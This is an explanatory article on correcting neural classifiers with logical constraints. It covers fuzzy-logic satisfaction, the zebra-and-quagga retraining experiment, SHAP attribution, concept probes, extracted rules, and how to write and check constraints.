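# Correcting neural classifiers with logical constraints

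## How a classifier is corrected with logic

A neural classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Its users sometimes notice a fault they can put into words, such as that it labels every striped horse a zebra, or that it gives different credit ratings to a man and a woman with the same finances. One way to correct such a fault is to write the required behaviour as a logical formula, called a constraint, measure how well the classifier satisfies it, and train the classifier further until that measure is high enough.

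*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) counts KBANN among the first systems to combine rules with neural networks. In 1989, Shavlik and Towell arranged KBANN's neurons according to hand-written rules, with input neurons for the supporting facts and output neurons for the final conclusions. Correction comes later, when a network already handles most inputs well but somebody objects to one part of its behaviour.

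### Classifiers and training

An image enters the network as a list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Successive layers of artificial neurons transform this list. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer has one neuron per class. If an image can belong to only one class, the softmax function converts the last layer's values into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If classes overlap, as "shark" and "fish" do, each class has a separate score between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns the image to every class whose score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

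Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. For a single image, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training algorithm averages the loss over a batch of images, computes a small change to each weight that would lower the average, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch.

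This loss does not measure which features a network uses to make its predictions. Suppose that every striped horse in the training images is a zebra. One network's zebra score depends on stripes and a horse's shape, while another's also depends on the colour of the stripes. Both can reach the same loss, so minimising it does not favour the second network. The difference between them appears only when they are tested on a horse with stripes of another colour.

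### Predicates, formulas and groundings

A predicate is a named property of an input, such as zebra(x), which means "x is a zebra". A few logical symbols join predicates into formulas.

| Formula | Reading | True when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A | not A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B | both are true |
| A ∨ B | A or B | at least one is true |
| A → B | if A, then B | A is false, or B is true |
| ∀x: A(x) | for all x, A(x) | A is true of every x under consideration |

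In A → B, A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. The formula is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false, so "If x is a shark, then x is a fish" is true of a bicycle, which is not a shark. A set of photographs with hardly any sharks will therefore satisfy this rule almost regardless of how the classifier labels sharks.

Giunchiglia and colleagues open with this rule as an example, ∀x: Shark(x) → Fish(x), and add a second that makes two classes mutually exclusive, ∀x: Shark(x) → ¬Trout(x). Most of the systems they survey use rules of this form, in which one or more conditions imply a single network output or its negation. Their general definition of the problem consists of the model's inputs and outputs, a set of examples whose labels may be incomplete, and a finite set of constraints that specify which outputs make sense for a given input.

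A formula has no truth value without a grounding, which connects its predicates to numbers. The predicate zebra(x) can take its value from the network's zebra score. A network trained only on animal names has no output for stripe(x), so that value must come from annotations in the data or from a concept probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to detect stripes.

These values are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the truth of a formula also becomes a matter of degree. Fuzzy logic computes this degree for each input by replacing each connective with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. "For all" becomes a kind of average of the degrees over a set of inputs, called the formula's satisfaction level on that set. This is weaker than the logician's "for all". According to a footnote in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* (2024), the computed value covers the available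 examples, whereas the logical statement may cover infinitely many. A rule with a satisfaction level of 0.94 on some set of photographs can still fail badly on photographs outside the set.

### Penalties, guarantees and more data

The arithmetic is smooth enough for the training algorithm to use, which makes a soft constraint possible. A soft constraint adds a logical loss to training, a penalty that falls as the outputs come closer to satisfying the formula. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the logical loss, where the constraint weight λ sets the balance between the two. The trained network may still violate the formula on some inputs.

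A classifier with a hard constraint cannot violate it. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe AWX, a 2018 classifier for hierarchies of labels, which predicts only the most specific classes and infers the broader ones from them, so it never outputs "shark" without "fish". Such guarantees suit rules about the network's own outputs. For a rule about stripes, a guarantee would be only as reliable as the probe that detects the stripes.

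The more familiar remedy is to collect more data. If a classifier mistakes brown striped horses for zebras, one can gather pictures of brown striped horses, give them a different label and retrain it. But the label doesn't specify why the original answer was wrong. If most of the new pictures are paintings, the classifier may learn to distinguish them from zebra photographs by the texture of the paint instead of the colour of the animal. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, object to this method on similar grounds. They argue that an explanation of the network's behaviour influences retraining only indirectly, through the data that someone collects after reading it, and that retraining commonly causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it had learned earlier. They do not test this method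 against correction with logic.

A formula specifies the offending feature directly, but a probe for a concept such as "black and white" still needs its own example pictures. In his doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, Wagner (2022) lists the need to gather such examples by hand for every concept as a disadvantage of the method.

### The correction cycle

*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) presents the procedure as an algorithm. The algorithm builds on Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that translates first-order formulas into differentiable arithmetic. The framework originally learned from data and rules in one process. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez split that process into stages so that a person could intervene between them.

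1. **Train.** The starting point is a knowledge base K, a set of formulas, and training looks for the weights θ that give K the highest combined satisfaction level. The labels are formulas as well. In a credit example, "for all x among the people who defaulted, D(x)" and "for all x among the others, ¬D(x)" take the place of the usual labelled data, with D(x) standing for the network's prediction of default. The program saves the resulting weights.
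2. **Query.** The user turns questions about the network into formulas: how does it treat a particular group, or a known borderline case? The program computes each formula's truth from the trained network's outputs.
3. **Compare.** The user has chosen a minimum t between 0 and 1. Any queried formula that scores below t goes into a list of new knowledge, K_new.
4. **Inspect.** An explanation method looks for faults that nobody thought to query. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features according to their contributions; in their credit example it exposed a difference in how the network used reported income for men and for women.
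5. **Add.** If the inspection turns up an undesired property, the user writes a formula against it and puts that into K_new too.
6. **Retrain.** K_new joins K, and training resumes from the saved weights instead of from random ones.
7. **Repeat.** The cycle starts over at the queries and runs until the user is content.

The user decides which rules the classifier should follow, and the comparison in the third step detects only those it does not follow. An unwanted rule that the network follows closely scores above the threshold, so the comparison misses it. The user has to recognise that rule as unwanted and write a formula for what should hold instead, which then scores low and enters K_new.

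Restarting from the saved weights is a good way to begin retraining because the network still has everything it learned before. Only the rest of K can preserve that behaviour as the weights change. While K includes the label formulas, a change that ruins the predictions on ordinary examples lowers the combined satisfaction level, so training tends to avoid it. Without the label formulas, training can satisfy the new formula even if this ruins those predictions.

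### The zebra and the quagga

The best-known experiment applying this cycle to images used GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard 1,000 classes include the zebra but not the quagga, an extinct relative with brown stripes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first reported the experiment in 2021, and Wagner's thesis and *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* report the same numbers, so these are three accounts of one experiment, with no independent replication among them.

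Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first grounded the predicates. They took Zebra(x) from the network's own output. For the others, they trained linear probes on the activations of an inner layer, usually the one just before the final classifying part, to detect stripes, dots, zigzags and "equid", the family of horses, donkeys and zebras. They trained each probe on 150 images of its concept, taken from the annotated Broden collection, and 150 negative examples. Wagner adds that he discarded any concept whose probe was less than 85% accurate.

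Then they queried the network. The formula ∀x: zebra(x) → stripe(x) asks whether the images that the network classifies as zebras also register as striped. A second formula runs the other way and combines two concepts:

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

The formula scored 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet images, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the network assigns any horse-like object with stripes to the class of zebras. The score is less informative than it looks because every picture of a teapot or a lorry satisfies the formula, whose antecedent is false for such images, and none of the accounts gives the number of striped, horse-like objects among the 3,000 images. A high score rules out many clear counterexamples, but it doesn't show whether the network was tested on hundreds of these objects or only a few.

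In one example, the network was given an image of a quagga, which was new to it. The probes detected an equid and stripes, and the network predicted "zebra". People may disagree about whether this is an error, since zoologists class the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra. The experiment does not depend on the answer, because Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suppose a user who wants the network to distinguish the two, and show how that user would make it do so.

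This user needs colour as a concept. Two more probes supply it, bw(x) for black-and-white objects and col(x) for colourful ones. The two exclude each other and share a softmax, so their scores add up to 1; a footnote points out that the rule below should therefore have the same satisfaction level with col(x) in place of ¬bw(x). The new constraint, φ₅, is

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

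Under the constraint, a striped equid that is not black and white is not a zebra. Five iterations of further training raised the constraint's satisfaction level from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga picture then had a zebra score of 0.08, and the degree of truth of "equid and striped" for the same picture was 0.97.

That last figure matters because an implication can also become true because its antecedent becomes false. If the retraining had only stopped the probes from detecting stripes on the quagga, φ₅ would have counted as satisfied on that picture without any useful change. With 0.97 for "equid and striped" and 0.08 for "zebra", the improvement on this image came through the consequent, as the user intended. The evidence would be stronger if Wagner and d'Avila Garcez had specified which weights the retraining altered. If it altered only the layers after the probes, the probes' readings, and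 therefore the 0.97, could not have changed.

The starting value of 0.09 is harder to explain. They attribute it to the network's tendency to classify striped equids as zebras regardless of colour. But an ordinary zebra is black and white, which makes the antecedent of φ₅ false and the formula true, and a picture of a lorry satisfies it too. Only a brown striped animal with a high zebra score counts against the rule. Under the thesis's averaging formulas, with the setting used there, a level of 0.09 means that at most about 17% of the images can fully satisfy φ₅, and the share in any broad sample of ImageNet would be higher.

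The accounts do not identify the images, so a reader cannot tell which of two plausible readings is right. The levels 0.09 and 0.94 may both come from a very small set, perhaps the quagga picture and a few like it. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since the thesis gives "if a then b" the value 1 − a + ab, and the quagga alone would then score at least 0.92 after retraining. Alternatively, the set may have consisted of real zebras that the colour probe failed to register as black and white. In that case, the retraining would have lowered the scores of animals that belong in the class.

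None of the accounts reports the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary zebras, which would settle much of this, or on the other 999 classes. Their only remark on performance is that explaining the network, before any retraining, does not change its predictions, because probes only read activations. The omission is serious because a network that never outputs "zebra" would satisfy φ₅ perfectly and give the quagga a zebra score as low as the one in the experiment. Label formulas in K would discourage that outcome, but the accounts do not mention whether the retraining included ImageNet's labels, and they allow the knowledge base to start out empty. They also do not name the class the network chose for the quagga once its zebra score had dropped to 0.08.

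A fuller test would run the retrained network on zebra photographs it had not seen in training, including difficult cases such as foals, whose stripes are brown. It would also compare the network's performance on the other classes before and after retraining. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) recommend that researchers report constraint satisfaction alongside accuracy. The quagga experiment reports only constraint satisfaction, but its purpose was more modest. In *NAI Review Revision*, his reply to the journal's referees, Wagner (2024) quotes one who treats the 2024 article as a position paper, and in the comments he lists, no referee asks for accuracy after retraining.

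## Finding the behaviour to correct

The user in the quagga experiment already knew which animal to try. An expert who takes over a classifier with good test accuracy rarely has such a hint and must first find out which features its predictions depend on. Feature attribution, concept probes, rule extraction and direct tests can all reveal faults that can be written as if-then rules, though each method misses some that another would find.

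### Feature attribution

Suppose that a network gives a loan applicant a score of 0.56, where higher scores mean safer borrowers, and that the average applicant gets 0.50. Feature attribution divides the difference of 0.06 among the facts in the application. SHAP, the method that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used in their credit example, does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques*, give the Shapley value of feature i as

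φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the score when the network has only the features in S. A network needs a value for every input, so SHAP usually fills the missing ones with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. The second bracket is the change in the score from adding feature i to S. The factor in front of it makes φᵢ the average of that change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

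With two features, income and missed payments, there are only two orders to consider.

| Features the network has | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Missed payments | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.56 |

Income raises the score by 0.20 if it joins first and by 0.16 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.18. Missed payments lower the score by 0.10 or 0.14, so their Shapley value is −0.12. The two values add up to the 0.06 that needed explaining. Twenty features would give more than a million combinations, so SHAP normally estimates the average from a random sample of them.

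To look for unequal treatment, an analyst averages the Shapley values of one feature separately for each group. If income adds 0.18 on average for men and 0.07 for women, the network may be giving women less credit for the same earnings, or it may be treating everyone alike and the women earn less. Suppose the score rises by the same amount w for each extra pound of anyone's income. The Shapley value of income is then w times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. The gap between men and women is w times the gap in their average incomes, so the group that earns less gets a lower value however the network uses gender. The analyst therefore has to compare men and women with similar finances before calling the gap a fault.

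SHAP also does not show whether a feature is a good reason for a decision. Bennetot and colleagues apply it to a model that predicts bipolar disorder from movement-sensor readings and depression scores, and it ranks variation in a patient's activity as the most influential feature. Only a psychiatrist can tell whether that makes medical sense, and Bennetot and colleagues point out that SHAP does not compare its results with expert judgement.

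The method works best when each input means something by itself. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and the Shapley value of one pixel is of little use to a zoologist. The same guide describes Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a class. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, the zoologist still can't tell from it whether the stripes, their colour or the outline of the animal raised the score.

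### Concept probes

A probe can separate these possibilities because the analyst chooses the concept. To build one for "striped", the analyst collects photographs with and without stripes, runs them through the network and records one layer's activations for each photograph as a list of numbers, z. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, finding weights v and an offset b that make v·z + b positive for the striped photographs and negative for the rest. The sigmoid function turns v·z + b into a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the truth value of stripe(x) in a formula.

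The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If most of the photographs with stripes show animals on grass and most of those without stripes show rooms, grass separates the two sets about as well as stripes do. The probe may then detect grass instead of stripes, and its accuracy on similar photographs will not reveal the mistake.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured the size of this problem. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on one layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each probe. All the probes separated their training photographs perfectly, which is to be expected when the layer has far more activations than there are photographs. On new photographs, the probes averaged 81% accuracy.

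Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the object. For "horse", the positive examples were horseless photographs that the first probe had misclassified as horses. The new probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the misclassified photographs may have contained cows or donkeys, so the second probe may have relied on more than pasture. Either way, a probe can come within seven points of the usual accuracy without being trained on any examples of the concept it is named after.

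They also swapped the backgrounds of the test photographs for random ones. In five runs, average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. A variant that ignores the position of a feature in the image fell from 85% to 57%, and the best of their ten probe types, which also used the objects' outlines in training, reached only 61%. More training photographs helped the standard probes. The unnatural look of cut-and-paste pictures may account for some of the fall. Even so, high accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept. The study covers only objects in a single network, and probes for stripes or colour could do better or worse.

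A probe can also detect a concept correctly when the network does not use that concept. For example, the activations may distinguish a brown coat from a black-and-white one while the zebra score stays the same for both. A sensitivity test checks for this by shifting the activations slightly in the direction v and recording whether the score of a class rises. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran this test with a "dog" probe on photographs of dogs, the scores of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected for a class to which dogs are irrelevant.

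In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out, even though concepts are generally easier to separate there. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer. The sensitivity test can also mislead, because if the probe confuses dogs with lawns, either one can raise the score. Before relying on the test, an analyst should try the probe on images that show one without the other, such as dogs indoors and lawns without dogs.

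### Extracted rules

A probe covers only concepts defined in advance, whereas rule extraction starts from the network's own filters and names them afterwards. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image to detect a local pattern. Its output, the feature map, records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) turns the filters of the last convolutional layer into the conditions of a set of rules.

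1. **Threshold the filters.** For each training image, the program reduces a filter's feature map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The filter counts as active if this number exceeds α times its mean over the training images plus γ times its standard deviation. Padalkar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.7, so a filter with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 8.8.
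2. **Learn the rules.** Every image is now a row of zeros and ones. A rule-learning algorithm, FOLD-SE-M, searches for conditions that cover many images of one class and few of the others, and then learns exceptions. A typical result is "class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is inactive and exception 1 does not apply".
3. **Name the filters.** The program takes the ten images that activate a filter most and keeps the parts where its feature map is strong. It compares these parts with segmentation masks, in which people have labelled each pixel with the object it belongs to. The filter gets the name of the object that fills the largest share of the visible area, together with any others within a chosen margin. With shares of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets, door".

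Once the filters have names, the rule from the second step might read "bathroom if there is a bathtub, no bed and no exception". A person with no training in machine learning can object to such a rule. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on desert roads and streets. One of its rules predicts "desert road" when sky is visible. Sky may separate the two classes well enough in the training photographs, but an expert can foresee that the rule might mislabel a street under an open sky. The paper's correction method, NeSyBiCor, takes objections of this kind as input.

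The names may be unreliable. The program ranks objects by area, so it may name a filter after large objects such as sky and walls rather than the small detail that activates it. *NeSyFOLD* checks the names by hand on test images that the rules classify correctly, but a name passes if just one of its objects is visible. Wider margins give longer names and better results on this check, so a good result may reflect a vague name.

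The rules also have to match the network. Fidelity is the share of images on which the rules and the network predict the same class. In the *NeSyFOLD* experiments, it fell quickly as the task grew.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49 |
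| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 |

With ten kinds of room, the rules and the network disagree on more than half of the images, so an odd rule is weak evidence that the network itself behaves oddly. Accuracy alone accounts for most of the 0.93 fidelity in the first row, because two classifiers that are right on 97% and 92% of the same images must agree on at least 89% of them, even if they use entirely different features. Fidelity on the images that the network gets wrong would be more informative about its faults, but the article does not report it.

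Most of the loss comes from reducing each filter to "active" or "inactive". Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) found that the rules from *ERIC*, an earlier system of the same kind, lost information, especially when they chained approximations of several layers. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) still describe such models as often less accurate than the original network.

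Long rule sets are also hard to read. They can be shortened with Elite BackProp, a training method that makes each class depend on only a few filters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this often reduces rule size by more than 60%, with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. For the bathroom and bedroom classes, the rules shrink from 28 conditions to 12 and fidelity stays at 0.93. However, Elite BackProp retrains the network, so an expert looking for faults in a network already in use cannot assume that the shorter rules apply to it.

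According to *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers*, convolutional networks suit the method because individual filters often correspond to distinct visual concepts. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no equivalent set of final filters to threshold.

### Direct tests

An expert can also check whether the network does what it should, without examining its internals. Some requirements concern only the outputs. For example, anything classified as a shark must also be classified as a fish, and a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A program can count how often the network violates such requirements on any collection of images, even unlabelled ones.

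Requirements about equal treatment compare two inputs. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* includes the query

∀x,y: Risk(x) = Risk(y) → (G(x) ↔ G(y))

where x and y belong to different groups, G is the network's decision, and ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. Two people in the same risk class should get the same decision. The test depends on who assigns the risk classes. In the article's gender example they represent the model's own assessment, so a model that wrongly put reliable women into a high-risk class could still pass.

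A more thorough test is to change only one fact, for instance by resubmitting an application with a different gender. If the score changes when everything else stays the same, gender affects it. Bennetot and colleagues use a program called DiCE to search for small changes that would reverse a prediction. One patient, aged 45 to 49, had a predicted probability of 0.28 for bipolar disorder. DiCE raised it to 0.52 by changing the age group to 65–69 and lowering a depression score from 25 to 20.5. The researchers interpret this as an effect of age. But another DiCE suggestion reached 0.64 with an age of 50 to 54 and a depression score of 21.2, so the depression score could be responsible for much of the change.

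Known exceptions are cases in which a convenient cue leads to the wrong answer, such as a horse on a beach. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues recall a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Testing it on a few photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass would have been enough to raise the suspicion that it relied on the background. But a direct test finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

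### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data it needs | Who can read the result | Cause or occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Ordinary inputs, plus group membership for comparisons between groups | Anyone who knows what the inputs mean | Shows which inputs moved the score, without a verdict on whether they should |
| Concept probe | Photographs with and without the concept, and access to activations | Anyone, provided that an analyst has tested the probe | Shows that a concept is detectable; a sensitivity test adds evidence that the network uses it |
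| Rule extraction | Training images, segmentation masks and access to the filters | A subject expert, as long as the rules are few | Suggests a cause, subject to fidelity and the accuracy of the names |
| Direct test | Cases that the expert selects or edits | Anyone | Shows occurrence; changing a single feature also tests the cause |

Rule extraction is the most useful of these methods for an expert who doesn't yet suspect any particular behaviour, at least when there are few classes. For numerical tables, attribution serves the same purpose with less preparation. Both methods suggest behaviours the classifier might have, and testing it directly is the best way to find out which ones it does have.

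### Confirming a fault

If an expert reads forty extracted rules and objects to the strangest, that rule may be an accident of the images used to extract it. The expert should therefore confirm the fault on images that were not used to find it. They should write down what counts as a fault before running the network on these images, and label doubtful ones without seeing the network's predictions.

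Errors should be counted only on images where the fault could occur. If the suspicion is that open sky makes the network mistake streets for desert roads, these are photographs of streets under an open sky. If the network calls 12 out of 40 of them desert roads, the error rate is 30%, but with so few photographs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Even if the network makes no errors, the fault may still be present. The upper 95% limit on the error rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of photographs, so 60 photographs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 5%.

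Counting errors on streets with open sky is not enough to link them to the sky, because the network may be bad at streets in general. The count has to be compared with the errors on streets with little or no visible sky. If the network makes 34 errors on 100 streets with open sky and 6 on 100 without, the difference is 28 percentage points, give or take about 10. If it makes 34 errors in both groups, a rule about sky would correct the wrong behaviour.

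Even a clear difference can have another cause, since streets with open sky may also have fewer buildings. Editing the sky out of the same photographs avoids this problem but produces some unnatural images. For credit decisions, the equivalent is to pair men and women whose finances match. Suppose the network reaches different decisions for the man and the woman in 24 of 200 such pairs, and favours the man in 21 of those 24. If gender made no difference, the 24 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 trials.

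Part of the fresh sample should stay out of the retraining, so that the expert can repeat the count on it afterwards.

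## Writing the correction as a logical constraint

Suppose the expert has confirmed that the network mistakes streets for desert roads when the sky is open. The next step is to write down what the network should do instead. A first attempt might be

∀x: sky(x) → ¬desert(x)

but this would do more harm than the fault itself. Nearly every photograph of a desert road shows the sky, so a network that obeyed the formula would get almost all the real desert roads wrong. The complaint was about streets, and the formula needs a predicate for them:

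∀x: street(x) ∧ sky(x) → ¬desert(x)

### From the complaint to the formula

The expert has to choose where the value of street(x) comes from. The network's street score would not help, because the network predicts only one class per photograph. It never predicts both "street" and "desert road", so its predictions satisfy the formula before any retraining. The photograph's label is a better source, but the ordinary loss already penalises the network for calling a labelled street a desert road, so the formula would only increase the penalty for that mistake in photographs with an open sky.

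Unlabelled photographs need another source. A probe could detect buildings, which streets usually have and desert roads usually lack. Metadata can be more reliable than a probe: if the camera recorded its coordinates, a map will show whether it was in a town. Only the training photographs need coordinates, because a soft constraint plays no part after training. With a probe for buildings, the formula becomes

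∀x: building(x) ∧ sky(x) → ¬desert(x)

The condition sky(x) is optional. It limits the correction to the kind of photograph on which the expert confirmed the fault. Without it, the rule would also cover buildings with no sky in view.

Some desert roads pass a petrol station or a motel, and the formula would exclude the right answer for them. If sand usually surrounds such buildings, the expert can make an exception:

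∀x: building(x) ∧ sky(x) ∧ ¬sand(x) → ¬desert(x)

Every exception needs another predicate, with its own source and its own errors.

"For all" has to range over a definite set of photographs. Here, that set should consist of photographs of roads and streets, preferably from more places than the original training data covers.

A one-way implication (→) is enough here. An equivalence (↔) would also require every photograph of anything other than a desert road to show a building, open sky and no sand. That is obviously wrong, but the same mistake is easier to miss in other rules. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) distinguishes two woodpeckers with the rule that if the head is red and the bill is dagger-shaped or all-purpose, the bird is a red-headed woodpecker. Two species, two head colours and three bill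 shapes give 12 combinations. The implication rules out two of them, the green woodpeckers with a red head and one of those bills. An equivalence would rule out six, including a red-headed woodpecker with a chisel-shaped bill. The implication still allows a red-headed woodpecker with a green head, so an expert who wants to exclude that bird must write a second rule.

Some published rules are equivalences. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving task in which a car stops if and only if there is a red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle. A car that stops only to let a passenger out breaks this rule.

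### Common types of constraint

Most corrections fit one of a few patterns. In the table, f(x) is the network's score for x, and gap(x, y) is the difference between f(x) and f(y).

| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | ∀x: ¬(red(x) ∧ green(x)) | A traffic light is not red and green at once |
| Class hierarchy | ∀x: trout(x) → fish(x) | Every trout is a fish |
| Required co-occurrence | ∀x: crossing(x) → pedestrian(x) ∨ cyclist(x) | Anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist |
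| Monotonicity | ∀x,y: x ≤ y → f(x) ≤ f(y) | An extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk |
| Stability | ∀x,y: distance(x, y) ≤ δ → gap(x, y) ≤ ε | Slight noise in a photograph hardly changes its score |
| Equal treatment | ∀x,y: twins(x, y) → gap(x, y) ≤ ε | A man and a woman with the same finances get nearly the same score |
| Ban on a concept | ∀x: desert(x) ↔ desert(x*) | Replacing the sky in a photograph does not change its class |

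*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) writes such requirements in the general form "for all inputs x₁ to xₖ, if condition Q holds of the inputs, then condition R holds of the network's outputs." Exclusion, hierarchy and co-occurrence need only one input at a time. The other types compare outputs on two inputs, so they must hold for every pair of inputs. Ten thousand photographs form about 50 million pairs, so in practice the expert has to select or construct the pairs that matter.

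The mutual exclusion and co-occurrence examples come from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which provides 243 rules for a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each road user or traffic light can have any of 41 labels, which describe what it is, what it is doing and where. Of the 243 rules, 214 only make two labels mutually exclusive, but together the rules reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million.

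For monotonicity, x ≤ y means that y has at least as high a value as x on the chosen feature and is otherwise the same. Regulators require monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). The requirement can also apply to several outputs for one person. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five, because the ten years include the five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained separate classifiers for each period from one to ten years on British patient data. The neural networks' predictions broke the rule at least once for over 99% of patients, compared with about 20% for logistic regression. Even a tiny drop in predicted risk from one period to the next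 counts as a violation, so these figures do not show how many violations would matter to a doctor.

A natural way to write stability is to require that any two inputs within a distance δ get the same class. If this rule applies to every possible image, the network can assign only one class, because a series of small changes leads from any image to any other. Two solutions are to apply the rule only around the training examples or to limit how much the score can change, as in the table.

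Equal treatment can also cover people who are similar but not identical. In Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, the gap between two people's scores may be at most a constant times the distance between them. If the constant is 2 and two applicants are 0.01 apart, their scores may differ by at most 0.02. How close two applicants' scores must be therefore depends on how the distance weights differences in income, age or postcode.

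The street formula restricts the network's answer but not which concepts it uses to reach that answer. The network can satisfy the formula by treating buildings as strong evidence against a desert road while open sky still raises the desert-road score, in which case it would keep mislabelling streets with few buildings. A ban on using the sky addresses this weakness by requiring the same answer for a photograph x and x*, a copy with a different sky. The formula sky(x) → ¬desert(x) would instead make the network treat sky as evidence against a desert road.

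### Checks before training

Some faults in a set of rules are visible before any training takes place. One is that the rules may conflict. Suppose that two experts contribute

∀x: sand(x) → desert(x)

∀x: building(x) → ¬desert(x)

A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, will report that both rules can hold together, since a photograph with neither sand nor buildings satisfies them. But no answer satisfies both rules for a photograph of a village in the Sahara, which contains both. To find the conflict, the expert has to add sand(x) and building(x) as facts and run the solver again. When the solver finds no solution, it can return a minimal unsatisfiable core, which *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) defines as the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. Here the core is the two rules and the two facts, and dropping any one of them removes the conflict.

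Training would produce no warning of this problem. If the desert-road score for the village is s, the first rule's degree of truth is s and the second's is 1 − s, so their average is 0.5 whatever the network outputs.

The expert should also look at what the rules entail. An implication A → B is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬B → ¬A, and the contrapositive may concern cases that the expert never considered. In the quagga experiment, the rule was that a striped equid that is not black and white is not a zebra. Its contrapositive is

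∀x: zebra(x) → ¬equid(x) ∨ ¬stripe(x) ∨ bw(x)

Every zebra is an equid and has stripes, so the only option left is bw(x), which requires every zebra to be black and white. But zebra foals have brown stripes, and adults can look brown in dust or evening light. A user who meant to exclude only quaggas would not want to exclude these animals. Quaggas had plain brown hindquarters, so a condition about the hindquarters would probably separate them from foals better than colour alone.

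Some entailed rules are redundant. If every trout is a fish and every fish is an animal, a third rule that every trout is an animal adds nothing, but training may count the same requirement twice. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues removed such rules from ROAD-R before settling on the final set.

Next, the expert counts how often the antecedent is true. Suppose 40 of 2,000 training photographs show a building, open sky and no sand. About half of random batches of 32 photographs would contain none of them, and the rule would provide no useful training signal in those batches.

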